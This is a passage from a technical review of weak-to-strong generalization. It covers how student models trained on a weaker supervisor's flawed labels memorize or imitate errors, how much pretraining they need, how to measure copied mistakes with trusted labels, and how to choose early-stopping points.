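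The same researchers also trained the models to translate from English into French, after replacing some of the reference translations with unrelated sentences. These errors have no pattern to imitate and do not all favor the same wrong answer. After ten epochs with 40% of the references replaced, Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. Qwen2's score fell from 44.8 to 42.7 after three epochs. GPT-2 could barely translate even when trained on correct references, and its score fell from 5.1 to 1.8 over thirty epochs.

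These results suggest that a pretrained model can withstand many random errors if it already has most of the skill it needs and the errors are inconsistent with one another. It is much more vulnerable to errors when there are only two possible answers, nearly half of the labels are wrong, and the mistakes depend on the input. The results do not show that newer language models memorize random errors sooner than BERT did.

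### How much pretraining a student needs

If pretraining gives the student its advantage, a student with too little pretraining should fail to outperform its supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. Each student learned to judge which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful from 4,000 labels from its supervisor.

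Students from the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. With more pretraining, the students' accuracy rose past their supervisors' and then leveled off with some fluctuation. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very frequently at the start, so the fifteenth comes at about step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3% of the way through pretraining. For simple preference judgments like these, any fully pretrained model is probably well past the point where students start to outperform their supervisors. A harder task might need much more pretraining.

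The researchers explain the result with a simplified model in which the true rule and the student's current rule are two directions in a high-dimensional space, separated by a distance D. If the labels were correct, the loss near the true rule would be shaped like a bowl with the true rule at the bottom. The weak labels tilt the bowl, which moves its lowest point, but when D is large the slope still leads toward the true rule.

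More precisely, within a certain region around the true rule, the pull toward it is at least

μD − φ

where μ measures how steep the bowl is and φ is the largest push that the supervisor's systematic errors can add. (The researchers call this property perturbed strong convexity.) With μ = 1 and φ = 0.2, a student at distance 0.7 feels a pull of at least 0.5. At distance 0.2 the guaranteed pull is zero, so the student may stop improving there.

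A student with random weights starts outside this region. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the true rule. The loss is almost flat there, so random variation between examples overwhelms the slope. On hard tasks, such a student fails to learn even from correct labels. The early checkpoints may therefore have failed because they could not yet learn the task, rather than because they copied more of the supervisor's mistakes.

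The theory can guarantee that a pretrained student will outperform its supervisor only when the supervisor lies outside the region and the student starts inside it. The supervisor's rule fits the weak labels perfectly, so it lies at the lowest point of the tilted bowl. If that point is inside the region, a student that trains long enough may reach it. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, well-initialized students did better than the supervisor at first, but in long runs their error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's.

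*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models the benefit of pretraining differently. Pretraining has already identified the small set of features relevant to the task, but the student must still learn how to combine them. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of that set, not on the much larger number of input dimensions. In both theories, pretraining helps the student find the rule, but the supervisor's errors still limit how closely the student is guaranteed to match it.

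The checkpoint experiments provide little evidence about memorization. Each student trained only a final linear layer, for a single epoch, so it had few opportunities to store individual labels. This design also weakens the finding that students did better when a linear classifier could read the correct answer from the checkpoint's features, because a student that is itself a linear layer on those features would be expected to do better in that case.

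### Which errors the order protects against

When a pretrained language model trains for many epochs on labels with random errors, it will probably learn the task first and memorize the errors later. The evidence for this is good when a task has several possible labels and the correct one is clearly the most common. The model may then perform well for several epochs before it declines. With two labels and an error rate near 40%, the outcome is much less predictable, so a developer should repeat the run with several seeds before trusting the result.

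In a single pass, random errors should do little lasting damage unless the data contain many duplicates.

The order offers little protection against systematic errors. BERT needed only about 100 examples to learn a new category well, and a supervisor's bias can easily affect that many labels in a dataset of 10,000. If the bias depends on something the student already represents, such as the length of an answer, the student will probably learn it along with the task during the fitting phase. Its validation score would then level off as BERT's did, after the student had already learned the bias.

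## Finding out which mistakes the student will copy

A developer should find out what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes before choosing training settings, because the remedy depends on it. Assuming that most mistakes are random is unsafe. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers inserted the errors themselves, and networks memorize realistic errors sooner than inserted ones.

### Realistic errors

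*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compares real and simulated errors on the task that Tänzer and colleagues gave BERT, which was to find names in news text. It includes six sets of flawed labels for the same 5,885 training sentences. The labels came from the dataset's original expert annotators, crowd workers (in two versions), automatic matching against databases of names, a combination of rules and other automatic labelers, and GPT-3.5.

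They also made a simulated version of each set by adding errors to correct labels. They made each kind of error, such as labeling an organization as a location, about as often as the real annotators had, but on randomly chosen words. In one sentence, crowd workers labeled "Swiss" as a location, an understandable mistake they might well repeat. In the simulated version, "Grand Prix" was labeled as a location instead.

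The researchers then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained multilingual model, for ten epochs on each version and tested it on correctly labeled sentences. Its average F1 was 74.4 after training on real errors and 76.9 after training on simulated ones.

| Source of the labels | Errors in the real labels (100 − F1) | Student's F1, real errors | Student's F1, simulated errors | Approximate PGR, real | Approximate PGR, simulated |
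|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5 | 89.8 | 93.7 | – | – |
| Crowd workers, best available answer | 15.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Name databases | 31.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Rules and other labelers | 40.4 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The 2.5-point difference understates the effect, because the simulated labels contained slightly more errors than the real ones. The PGR columns account for this difference in errors. They use the F1 of the training labels as the supervisor's score and 94.0, the student's F1 after training on correct labels, as the ceiling. The PGR values are approximate because the labels and the student were scored on different sentences. The expert labels have no PGR because their F1 was already above the ceiling. On average, students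 recovered about 0.18 of the gap with real errors and 0.38 with simulated ones.

The rule-based labels are an exception, since the student did better with their real errors than with simulated ones. The reason is unclear, but the result is evidence against treating all real supervisors alike.

When Merdjanovska and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs, the models eventually fitted almost all the labels, whether the errors were real or simulated. With simulated errors, their predictions matched the correct labels more often than the training labels during the early epochs, as BERT's had. With real errors, their predictions matched the flawed training labels more often from the start. A model with random initial weights did the same, so pretraining does not explain this early match with the flawed labels.

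The researchers call this immediate memorization, but much of it is probably imitation. When more than 30% of the labels were wrong, the models also did worse on names that never appeared in training, so they had learned something more general than individual wrong labels. With the expert labels and the better crowd labels, the models did about as well on unseen names as on names with correct training labels, so most of the damage was limited to names the annotators had mislabeled.

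*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar difference for photographs. The researchers paid three crowd workers to label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and released the results as CIFAR-10N. About 18% of a single worker's labels were wrong. For a harder version, they used a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. A standard image network trained on this version reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 86.7% when it was trained on simulated errors that confused the same classes equally often. With one worker's labels, the difference was between 4.5 and 6 points. The network also fitted the human errors more readily than the simulated ones.

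The researchers traced the difference to how the workers' mistakes depended on the look of the image. When they sorted each class's photographs into five clusters by appearance, the workers' mistakes varied from cluster to cluster, while the simulated ones did not. A network can therefore learn that deer that look a certain way tend to get a particular wrong label. But the difference was only 1.2 points with standard training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with early-learning regularization did slightly better with human errors than with simulated ones.

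Few direct comparisons of this kind exist for larger language models. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites the NoiseBench result as a reason to treat inserted errors as only a stand-in for real ones. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined three sets of model-written labels for each of four datasets and found no type of error common to them all. Its student models, DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, were both small.

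Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for larger students in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, using 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong experiment. They also trained a strong model on correct labels, called the strong ceiling. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling got right, the students were correct 71.9% of the time. Each question had only two answers, so in the other 28% of cases the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer. Not all of these were copied mistakes, since a second model trained on correct labels would also have missed some of the questions.

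### The part of an error that a student can represent

In theory, a student copies only the errors that its own features can express. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) turned this idea into a formula for a student that keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only how to combine them.

Think of a model's predictions on all possible inputs as a single point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between the predictions. The predictions that the student can produce form a flat surface, like a sheet of paper. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point on the sheet closest to the supervisor. If the correct answer also lies on the sheet, then

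student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the errors are squared distances from the correct answer, and the misfit is the squared distance between the student and the supervisor.

Suppose the supervisor is 3 units away from the correct answer along the sheet and 4 units above it. By the Pythagorean theorem, its squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student moves to the nearest point on the sheet, which is directly below the supervisor and 3 units from the correct answer. Its squared error is therefore 9, and the misfit is 4² = 16, which equals the improvement (25 − 9). For any convex set that contains the correct answer, the improvement is at least as large as the misfit, and it can be larger if the set has a curved edge. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

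Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement was close to the misfit in experiments on artificial tasks and on predicting molecular properties. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the losses used in classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related inequality that does not require a convex set.

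Misfit is an appealing measure because it can be computed without correct labels. But a large misfit is a good sign only if the student can represent the correct answer, or something close to it. When Charikar and colleagues instead had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. Disagreement with the supervisor can therefore mean either that the student has filtered out mistakes or that it has failed to learn the task.

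#### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

A two-dimensional example by Li and Cai shows how much the direction of the supervisor's errors matters. The student can represent only points on a horizontal line, and the correct answer lies √2 above that line. Even with correct labels, the student's best possible answer is the point directly below, which has a squared error of 2.

Two scenarios each have two supervisors, one with a squared error of 8 and the other with a squared error of 2, so the average is 5 in both. The scenarios differ only in the directions of the errors.

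| Scenario | Supervisor's squared error | Direction of the error | Squared error of a student trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | vertical | 2 |
| A | 2 | horizontal | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| B | 8 | horizontal | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| B | 2 | vertical | 2 |

Because the student cannot move up or down, it copies all of a supervisor's horizontal error and none of the vertical error. The students' average squared error is therefore 3 in scenario A, which is lower than the supervisors' average, and 6 in scenario B, which is higher.

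Within scenario A, the less accurate supervisor even produces the better student. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would choose wrongly.

A developer needs some correct labels, or other knowledge of the task, to tell whether training on a supervisor's labels will help or hurt. More unlabeled data would not be enough. Li and Cai constructed two cases that have the same inputs, supervisor predictions and student predictions, and differ only in the correct answers. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in the first case and raises it by 1 in the second.

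These results assume a student that is linear in its features. A large network that updates all its parameters can fit almost any set of labels, so it can represent almost any error. The useful distinction is then how fast it learns each pattern, as in the calculation with λ above. In a short training run, an error that the student learns very slowly has almost the same effect as one it cannot represent.

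### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues tested directly how much the ease of imitation matters. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family, using SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly.

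Students in this experiment did little better than their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random ones, the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it was roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added.

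The researchers also compared different kinds of mistakes in full fine-tuning, always with the same number of errors. They flipped the labels of either random examples, the longest examples, the shortest examples, the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or the examples it got right with the most confidence. The PGR varied widely between these versions. Students overfitted much faster to mistakes on the longest examples than to a real weak model's mistakes. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

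In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" (or "incorrect", depending on the weak label). The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The students had the same pretrained knowledge, but copying the stated opinion had become the easiest way to lower the loss.

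This result gives some weight to their warning that future models may be very good at predicting human judgments. A model that can predict an annotator's judgment already has roughly the information in that added sentence. Its prediction would be less reliable than a label printed in the prompt, so the effect should be weaker.

#### Mistakes that models share

A student may also make some of its supervisor's mistakes before it sees any weak labels. Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are with a score that corrects for chance, based on an earlier measure called error consistency. For questions with two possible answers, it is

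k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where "observed" is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 80%, the expected share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the observed share is 0.87, then k = 0.13 / 0.26 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the models share no more mistakes than chance would produce. For questions with more answers, the researchers' own version also takes account of the models' probabilities and of which wrong answer each one gives.

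Researchers sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group on two sets of difficult questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In the researchers' weak-to-strong experiments, students also improved less on tasks where the students' mistakes before training resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student.

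The trend with capability comes from comparing models of similar accuracy, so it does not show that a strong student shares the mistakes of a much weaker supervisor. The researchers also did not establish that similarity causes the smaller improvement. But the trend is a good reason not to use a second language model as the only check on the first, because if both make the same mistake, their agreement will look like confirmation.

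### Testing a student with trusted labels

A developer can measure most of this with a modest set of trusted labels. Suppose the task has two possible answers and the supervisor is right 80% of the time. The developer obtains trusted labels for 2,000 randomly chosen examples, puts 1,000 of them into the training data with the supervisor's labels, and keeps the other 1,000 out. Each half contains about 200 supervisor mistakes. The developer uses the trusted labels only for measurement, not to train the student.

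The examples must be a random sample. Checking only the cases where the student and supervisor disagree would save money, but on a two-answer task it would miss every copied mistake, because the student and supervisor agree whenever a mistake is copied.

1. Before fine-tuning, prompt the student for its own answers. Record how often it already gives the supervisor's wrong answer.
2. Test whether the supervisor's errors are predictable. Take the student's embeddings (the lists of numbers with which it represents each example internally) and train a simple classifier on some of the trusted examples to predict where the supervisor is wrong. Then test it on the rest. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct label. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.
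3. Fine-tune the student on the weak labels. On the examples kept out of training, measure its agreement with the supervisor separately where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong.
4. Measure the agreement with wrong labels again, this time on the trusted examples that were in the training data.

The table shows invented results for five students. The three columns on agreement with wrong labels give the share of the supervisor's mistakes that each student repeats.

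| Student | Agrees with wrong labels before fine-tuning | Agrees with right labels, new examples | Agrees with wrong labels, new examples | Agrees with wrong labels, training examples | AUC | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 95% | 22% | 25% | 0.55 | 91.6% |
| B | 20% | 93% | 24% | 85% | 0.55 | 89.6% |
| C | 20% | 96% | 70% | 74% | 0.85 | 82.8% |
| D | 60% | 95% | 62% | 64% | 0.80 | 83.6% |
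| E | 30% | 72% | 28% | 29% | 0.55 | 72.0% |

Student A has learned the task and copied almost none of the supervisor's mistakes. It repeats 22% of the mistakes the supervisor makes on new examples, but it made nearly as many of them before training, probably because those questions are hard.

Student B has memorized its training labels. It repeats most of the wrong ones but few of the supervisor's mistakes on new examples. Fewer passes over the data, earlier stopping or stronger regularization should help, although B is only two points less accurate than A on new examples.

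Student C imitates its supervisor. It repeats 70% of the supervisor's mistakes on examples it has never seen, up from 20% before fine-tuning, and the high AUC suggests that it can recognize where those mistakes occur. Its overall agreement with the supervisor, about 91%, is also a warning sign, because the supervisor is right only 80% of the time and any agreement above that must include shared mistakes. The developer should look for what the mislabeled examples have in common, then correct those labels or find a supervisor without that bias.

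Student D is about as accurate as C and repeats nearly as many of the supervisor's mistakes, but it already made almost all of them before fine-tuning. The weak labels did not cause the problem, but training on them did not correct it either. A new supervisor will help only if it is right where both the student and the old supervisor are wrong.

Student E repeats few mistakes, but it also rejects 28% of the correct labels. It has not learned the task, perhaps because training was too short. A developer who looked only at agreement with wrong labels could mistake E for A.

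#### Reading the results with care

A high AUC does not guarantee that the student will copy the errors. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 40% of the hard questions and 5% of the easy ones. A classifier can predict the supervisor's mistakes fairly well by recognizing hard questions, but most labels on those questions are still correct. On a two-answer task, the labels favor the wrong answer only in groups where more than half of them are wrong. The developer should therefore also check the share of wrong labels among the examples the classifier rates most suspicious. A low AUC does not rule out copying either, because a student trained on 100,000 weak labels may find a pattern that a classifier trained on a few hundred examples misses.

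The number of mistakes in the sample limits the precision of the results. A measured agreement of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points with 200 mistakes and about 18 points with 30. A supervisor that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 examples, so the developer would need about 4,000 examples in each half to find 200.

Two checks that take less work can come first. If the supervisor is a language model that samples its answers, the developer can ask it to label the same examples several times. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists such sampling among the sources of random error. Answers that change between attempts suggest random error, but a mistake that stays the same may not be part of a pattern the student can learn.

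The developer can also train just a linear layer on the student's frozen features before fine-tuning the full model. Burns and colleagues found that this was much faster than fine-tuning and gave qualitatively similar results. This pilot reveals imitation better than memorization, because a linear layer has less capacity to store individual labels.

Trusted labels can also be wrong or too narrow. Wei and colleagues describe photographs of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish" but crowd workers tended to answer "man". Both answers are reasonable, but comparing them with the official label would count "man" as a mistake.

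The harder problem is that people can produce trusted labels only for examples they can check. If a supervisor's bias appears mainly on questions too hard for anyone to check, a student could look like A on the trusted set and behave like C on the rest. Including the hardest examples that experts can still check, and reporting their results separately, would at least show whether copying increases with difficulty.

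## Choosing when to stop

Stopping earlier gives the student less time to learn its supervisor's mistakes, but also less time to learn the task. The best stopping point can come before the student has seen all its data once.

### How much a better stopping point can gain

Burns and colleagues measured their students' accuracy against correct labels throughout training on the ChatGPT preference data. When the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, accuracy usually rose until the end. When it was much larger, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The decline probably came from imitating the supervisor, since the students had not yet seen any example twice.

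To measure the effect of this decline, the researchers picked the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the correct test labels. On the preference data, this raised the typical PGR by about 0.05 compared with the end of training, a large gain for a task on which students usually recovered only about 0.10 of the gap. On the language tasks, the best checkpoint had a PGR about 0.15 higher than the final one and about 0.10 higher than the one chosen using weak labels. Choosing with weak labels therefore achieved only about a third of the possible gain. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR gain of 0.15 equals 4.5 percentage points of accuracy.

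These gains are upper limits, because the researchers chose each checkpoint with the same labels they used to report its accuracy. They call this "cheating" and note that random variation may have slightly inflated the best scores. The gains also depend on the rest of the training setup. For much larger students, choosing checkpoints by correct labels instead of weak ones gained about 0.15 with ordinary training, but only about 0.05 with an extra loss term that rewards confident predictions.

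*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in small open models. Students from the GPT-2 and Pythia families learned to pick the less harmful of two answers by training on 4,000 examples labeled by the smallest model in their family. With more epochs, the students' accuracy fell toward the supervisor's, and the largest GPT-2 student ended up below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%.

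The students became better calibrated over the same period, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Their supervisors were well calibrated, and the students were becoming more like them. A developer therefore can't take better calibration as a sign that more training is helping.

Yao and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the student's loss can be from the supervisor's:

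|student's loss − supervisor's loss| ≤ C√D

Both losses are measured against the correct answers, D is the average disagreement between supervisor and student, and C is a constant. Training on weak labels lowers D, so a student trained until D is close to zero must be about as good as its supervisor. When D is large, the student can be better or worse than its supervisor.

### Why weak labels can choose the wrong checkpoint

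Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of examples in a task with two possible answers, and the developer saves two checkpoints of the student.

| Checkpoint | Agrees with right labels | Agrees with wrong labels | Overall agreement with the supervisor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 25% | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| Late | 96% | 70% | 90.8% | 82.8% |

The late checkpoint is 8 points worse, but it appears almost 10 points better if the supervisor also labeled the validation set. Most of the extra agreement comes from copying the supervisor's mistakes.

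Weak labels are much more useful when the errors are random. If the supervisor is wrong on a fraction e of examples and the student's accuracy is a, the expected agreement on new examples is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The more accurate checkpoint tends to agree more with the weak labels, as long as fewer than half of those labels are wrong. But label errors shrink the difference between checkpoints. A 3-point difference in accuracy becomes a 1.8-point difference in agreement when 20% of the labels are wrong, and a 0.6-point difference when 40% are wrong. Compared with error-free labels, the developer needs roughly 3 times as many validation labels to detect the difference in the first case and 25 times as many in the second.

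A weakly labeled validation set can also work when its errors are systematic, as long as most labels on similar examples are correct. In the next-digit experiment by Baygorrea and Gomes, at most 40% of each digit's labels were wrong, and choosing the stopping point with 1,000 equally flawed validation labels lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. But if an annotator always prefers the longer answer, using their labels could lead a developer to choose a checkpoint that has learned this bias. A developer who has only weak labels cannot tell which case applies.

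### What theory predicts about stopping

#### Few labels and many labels

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes an artificial task in which the need to stop early depends on the number of weak labels. Each input contains some noise and two clues to the answer, each of which is easy or hard. The supervisor is a linear model, which cannot use the hard clues because they appear with either a plus or a minus sign and mean the same thing either way. On inputs with only hard clues, its labels are no better than chance.

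The student is a two-layer network that can use both easy and hard clues. It learns the hard ones from inputs that contain one of each, because the supervisor uses the easy clue to label those inputs correctly.

In the experiments, 30% of inputs had only hard clues, and the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. The researchers trained students on three different numbers of labels:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them, but its accuracy on new inputs stayed close to the supervisor's.
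- With 2,000 labels, the student's accuracy on new inputs eventually rose above the supervisor's without early stopping.
- With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect on new inputs while it still agreed with only about 85% of its training labels. With further training, its agreement with those labels rose and its accuracy on new inputs fell.

For large datasets, Oh and colleagues proved that there is a time at which the student gives the correct answer on every training input, including all the mislabeled ones. For small datasets, they proved that fitting every label can be either harmless or harmful, depending on the size of

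np²s⁴ / (σ⁴d)

where n is the number of labels, p is the share of inputs with both kinds of clue, s is the strength of the hard clue, σ is the size of the noise in each dimension, and d is the number of dimensions. This quantity is about 0.5 in the run with 75 labels and 13.5 in the run with 2,000.

The researchers observed the later decline in the large dataset but did not prove it. Their explanation is that once the student is confident on inputs with both clues, those inputs contribute little to the gradient. The inputs with only hard clues then matter more, and half of their labels are wrong. These wrong labels produce the largest gradients, so the student begins to lose what it had learned about the hard clues.

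A test with altered MNIST digits gave a similar but noisier pattern. The supervisors were about 86% accurate. After 300 epochs, students were 84.6% accurate with 500 weak labels, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. Accuracy for the same number of labels had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points across runs, so the drop between 1,500 and 2,500 labels could be partly chance.

If real tasks behave this way, a developer who collects more labels from the same supervisor should choose the stopping point again, because a schedule that worked for 2,000 labels could be harmful for 20,000.

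#### Unlimited labels

Early stopping can also limit imitation when the student has so many labels that it never needs to repeat one. Medvedev and colleagues showed this in 2025 for random-feature networks, whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the output weights change. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works out how the result depends on the stopping time.

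In both analyses, the supervisor has a limited number of units and learns from correct answers as well as that limit allows. The student has unlimited units and trains on the supervisor's outputs. As in the earlier linear calculation, the student learns some patterns faster than others, and if it trains forever, it ends up with exactly the supervisor's error.

A student that stops training early enough can do much better, because the supervisor's errors lie mostly in complex patterns near the limit of what the supervisor can represent. The student learns those patterns slowly, so it can learn the task first if the task is simpler than the errors.

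For targets of a single level of complexity, a student stopped at the right time has an error proportional to the square of the supervisor's, when both errors are measured as fractions of the target's total squared size. If the supervisor's error is 1%, the student's could be on the order of 0.01%. Medvedev and colleagues proved that no stopping time can improve on this squared relationship. The newer results depend on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette have not proved for these networks, although it closely matched their simulations.

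The improvement is smaller when the task mixes simple and complex parts. If one part is too complex for the supervisor to represent, the student cannot recover it at any stopping time. Even if the supervisor can represent both, they may need different stopping times. In one example with d input dimensions, the supervisor's error shrinks like 1/d³, and the student's best error is about 1/d⁵, larger than the 1/d⁶ that might be expected from a well-stopped student. By the time the student has learned the small complex part, it has also copied the supervisor's errors on the main part.

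A real task could have the same conflict between common, simple cases and rare, complicated ones. The developer should therefore compare checkpoints on important subgroups as well as on overall accuracy.

#### When stopping early does not help

Large networks may not need early stopping if the errors are random. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. Of these, 1,400 showed automobiles, each randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small and shallow networks became less accurate on new images of cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles' labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label. The result was similar when the researchers gave random labels to some of the cats and dogs instead.

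They derived an exact condition for a simpler model, a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. One part of the kernel, of strength μ₁, learns the shared rule. Another part, of strength μ₂, allows the model to fit individual labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps only when

μ₁/μ₂ > 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 when 20% are, and 0.55 when 40% are. Early stopping therefore helps a wider range of kernels when the labels are noisier. A model with plenty of capacity for individual labels can store the exceptions without changing the shared rule much. For one kernel examined in detail, the best stopping time improved accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Whenever stopping helped, a well-chosen penalty on the size of the solution did slightly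 better.

Baygorrea and Gomes got a very different result, with losses of up to 66 points when they continued training to the end. Their network was small and shallow, and in their worst case 80% of the labels were wrong. The cat-and-dog experiments may be the better guide for a large pretrained student, but they don't justify training longer on labels with systematic errors.

### Choosing a checkpoint with trusted labels

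With a few hundred trusted labels, a developer can compare checkpoints directly.

1. Divide the trusted examples into one set for choosing the checkpoint and another for reporting its accuracy. Keep both out of training.
2. Save checkpoints frequently at the beginning, for example after 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the first epoch, and less often after that. A developer who saves only at the end of each epoch could miss the best point entirely.
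3. Test all the checkpoints on the same items.
4. Choose the most accurate one. If several are too close to separate, the earlier one has had less time to copy mistakes, but check that it has also learned the rare categories.

Using the same items for every checkpoint greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose two checkpoints differ by 3 points in accuracy and give different answers on 10% of items in a two-answer task. Score each item +1 if only the first checkpoint is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the difference in accuracy, 0.03, and the variance of a single score is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991. For the difference to equal two standard errors,

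0.03 = 2√(0.0991/n)

which gives n ≈ 440. If the developer instead tested each checkpoint on its own items, and both were about 80% accurate, the variance of the difference would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n = 0.32/n. Each checkpoint would then need about 1,400 items, or 2,800 in total.

With a sample of 440 items and a true difference of 3 points, the measured difference will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 890 items.

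The developer can save more work by running both checkpoints on unlabeled items and asking experts to label only those where the checkpoints disagree, since the other items don't affect the difference in accuracy. The experts would then label about 44 of 440 items. If one checkpoint is 3 points better, it will be right on about 29 of these and the other on about 15. The developer can't use these 44 labels to measure how accurate either checkpoint is, or how many mistakes both have copied, and still needs a random sample for that.

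The second trusted set corrects for the bias introduced by picking the checkpoint that scores best on the first. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally accurate and each pair disagrees on 10% of items. On a sample of 440 items, the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 1.6 points above its true accuracy on average. A developer who reported that score would overstate the student's accuracy and could mistake luck for a benefit of early stopping.

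### Stopping without trusted labels

Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on MNIST with random errors. The table shows how many points of accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch.

| Stopping rule | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
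| Best agreement with 500 flawed validation labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Best agreement with 5,000 flawed validation labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stop when predictions change least | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

These results come from a small image network, and there is little evidence on how the rules perform for language models trained by weaker ones.

Stopping when the training loss plateaued, defined as falling by less than 1% over five epochs, was almost as bad as never stopping. The loss keeps falling while the network memorizes wrong labels, so it levels off only after most of the damage is done. The training loss is no better as a guide when the errors are systematic, because learning the supervisor's bias also lowers it.

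A developer can fix a short training budget in advance, such as half an epoch. This limits memorization and is easy to do, but no single budget suits every student. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, a budget short enough for students much larger than their supervisors would have stopped others while they were still improving. A short budget can also end before the student has learned rare categories, as BERT's slow start on unfamiliar ones suggests. The safest way to set the budget is probably to find the best stopping point on a similar task with known answers, using the same student, learning rate and number of labels. The supervisor should also make similar mistakes on both tasks, which is hard to verify.

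**A change in the student's predictions.** The last rule in the table is Label Wave, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024. It tracks the share of training examples whose predicted answer changes from one epoch to the next, and stops training when that share reaches its first low point. In the MNIST runs, the share fell as the network learned the digits, then rose as the network's predictions began to switch to the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes used correct labels to choose the version of the rule shown here, so a developer without correct labels might do slightly worse.

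Most fine-tuning runs have too few epochs to compare one with the next. A developer could instead record the student's answers on a fixed set of examples every few hundred steps. But the rule depends on the student learning the task first and changing its answers later. If it learns the supervisor's bias together with the task, there may be no second rise to detect.

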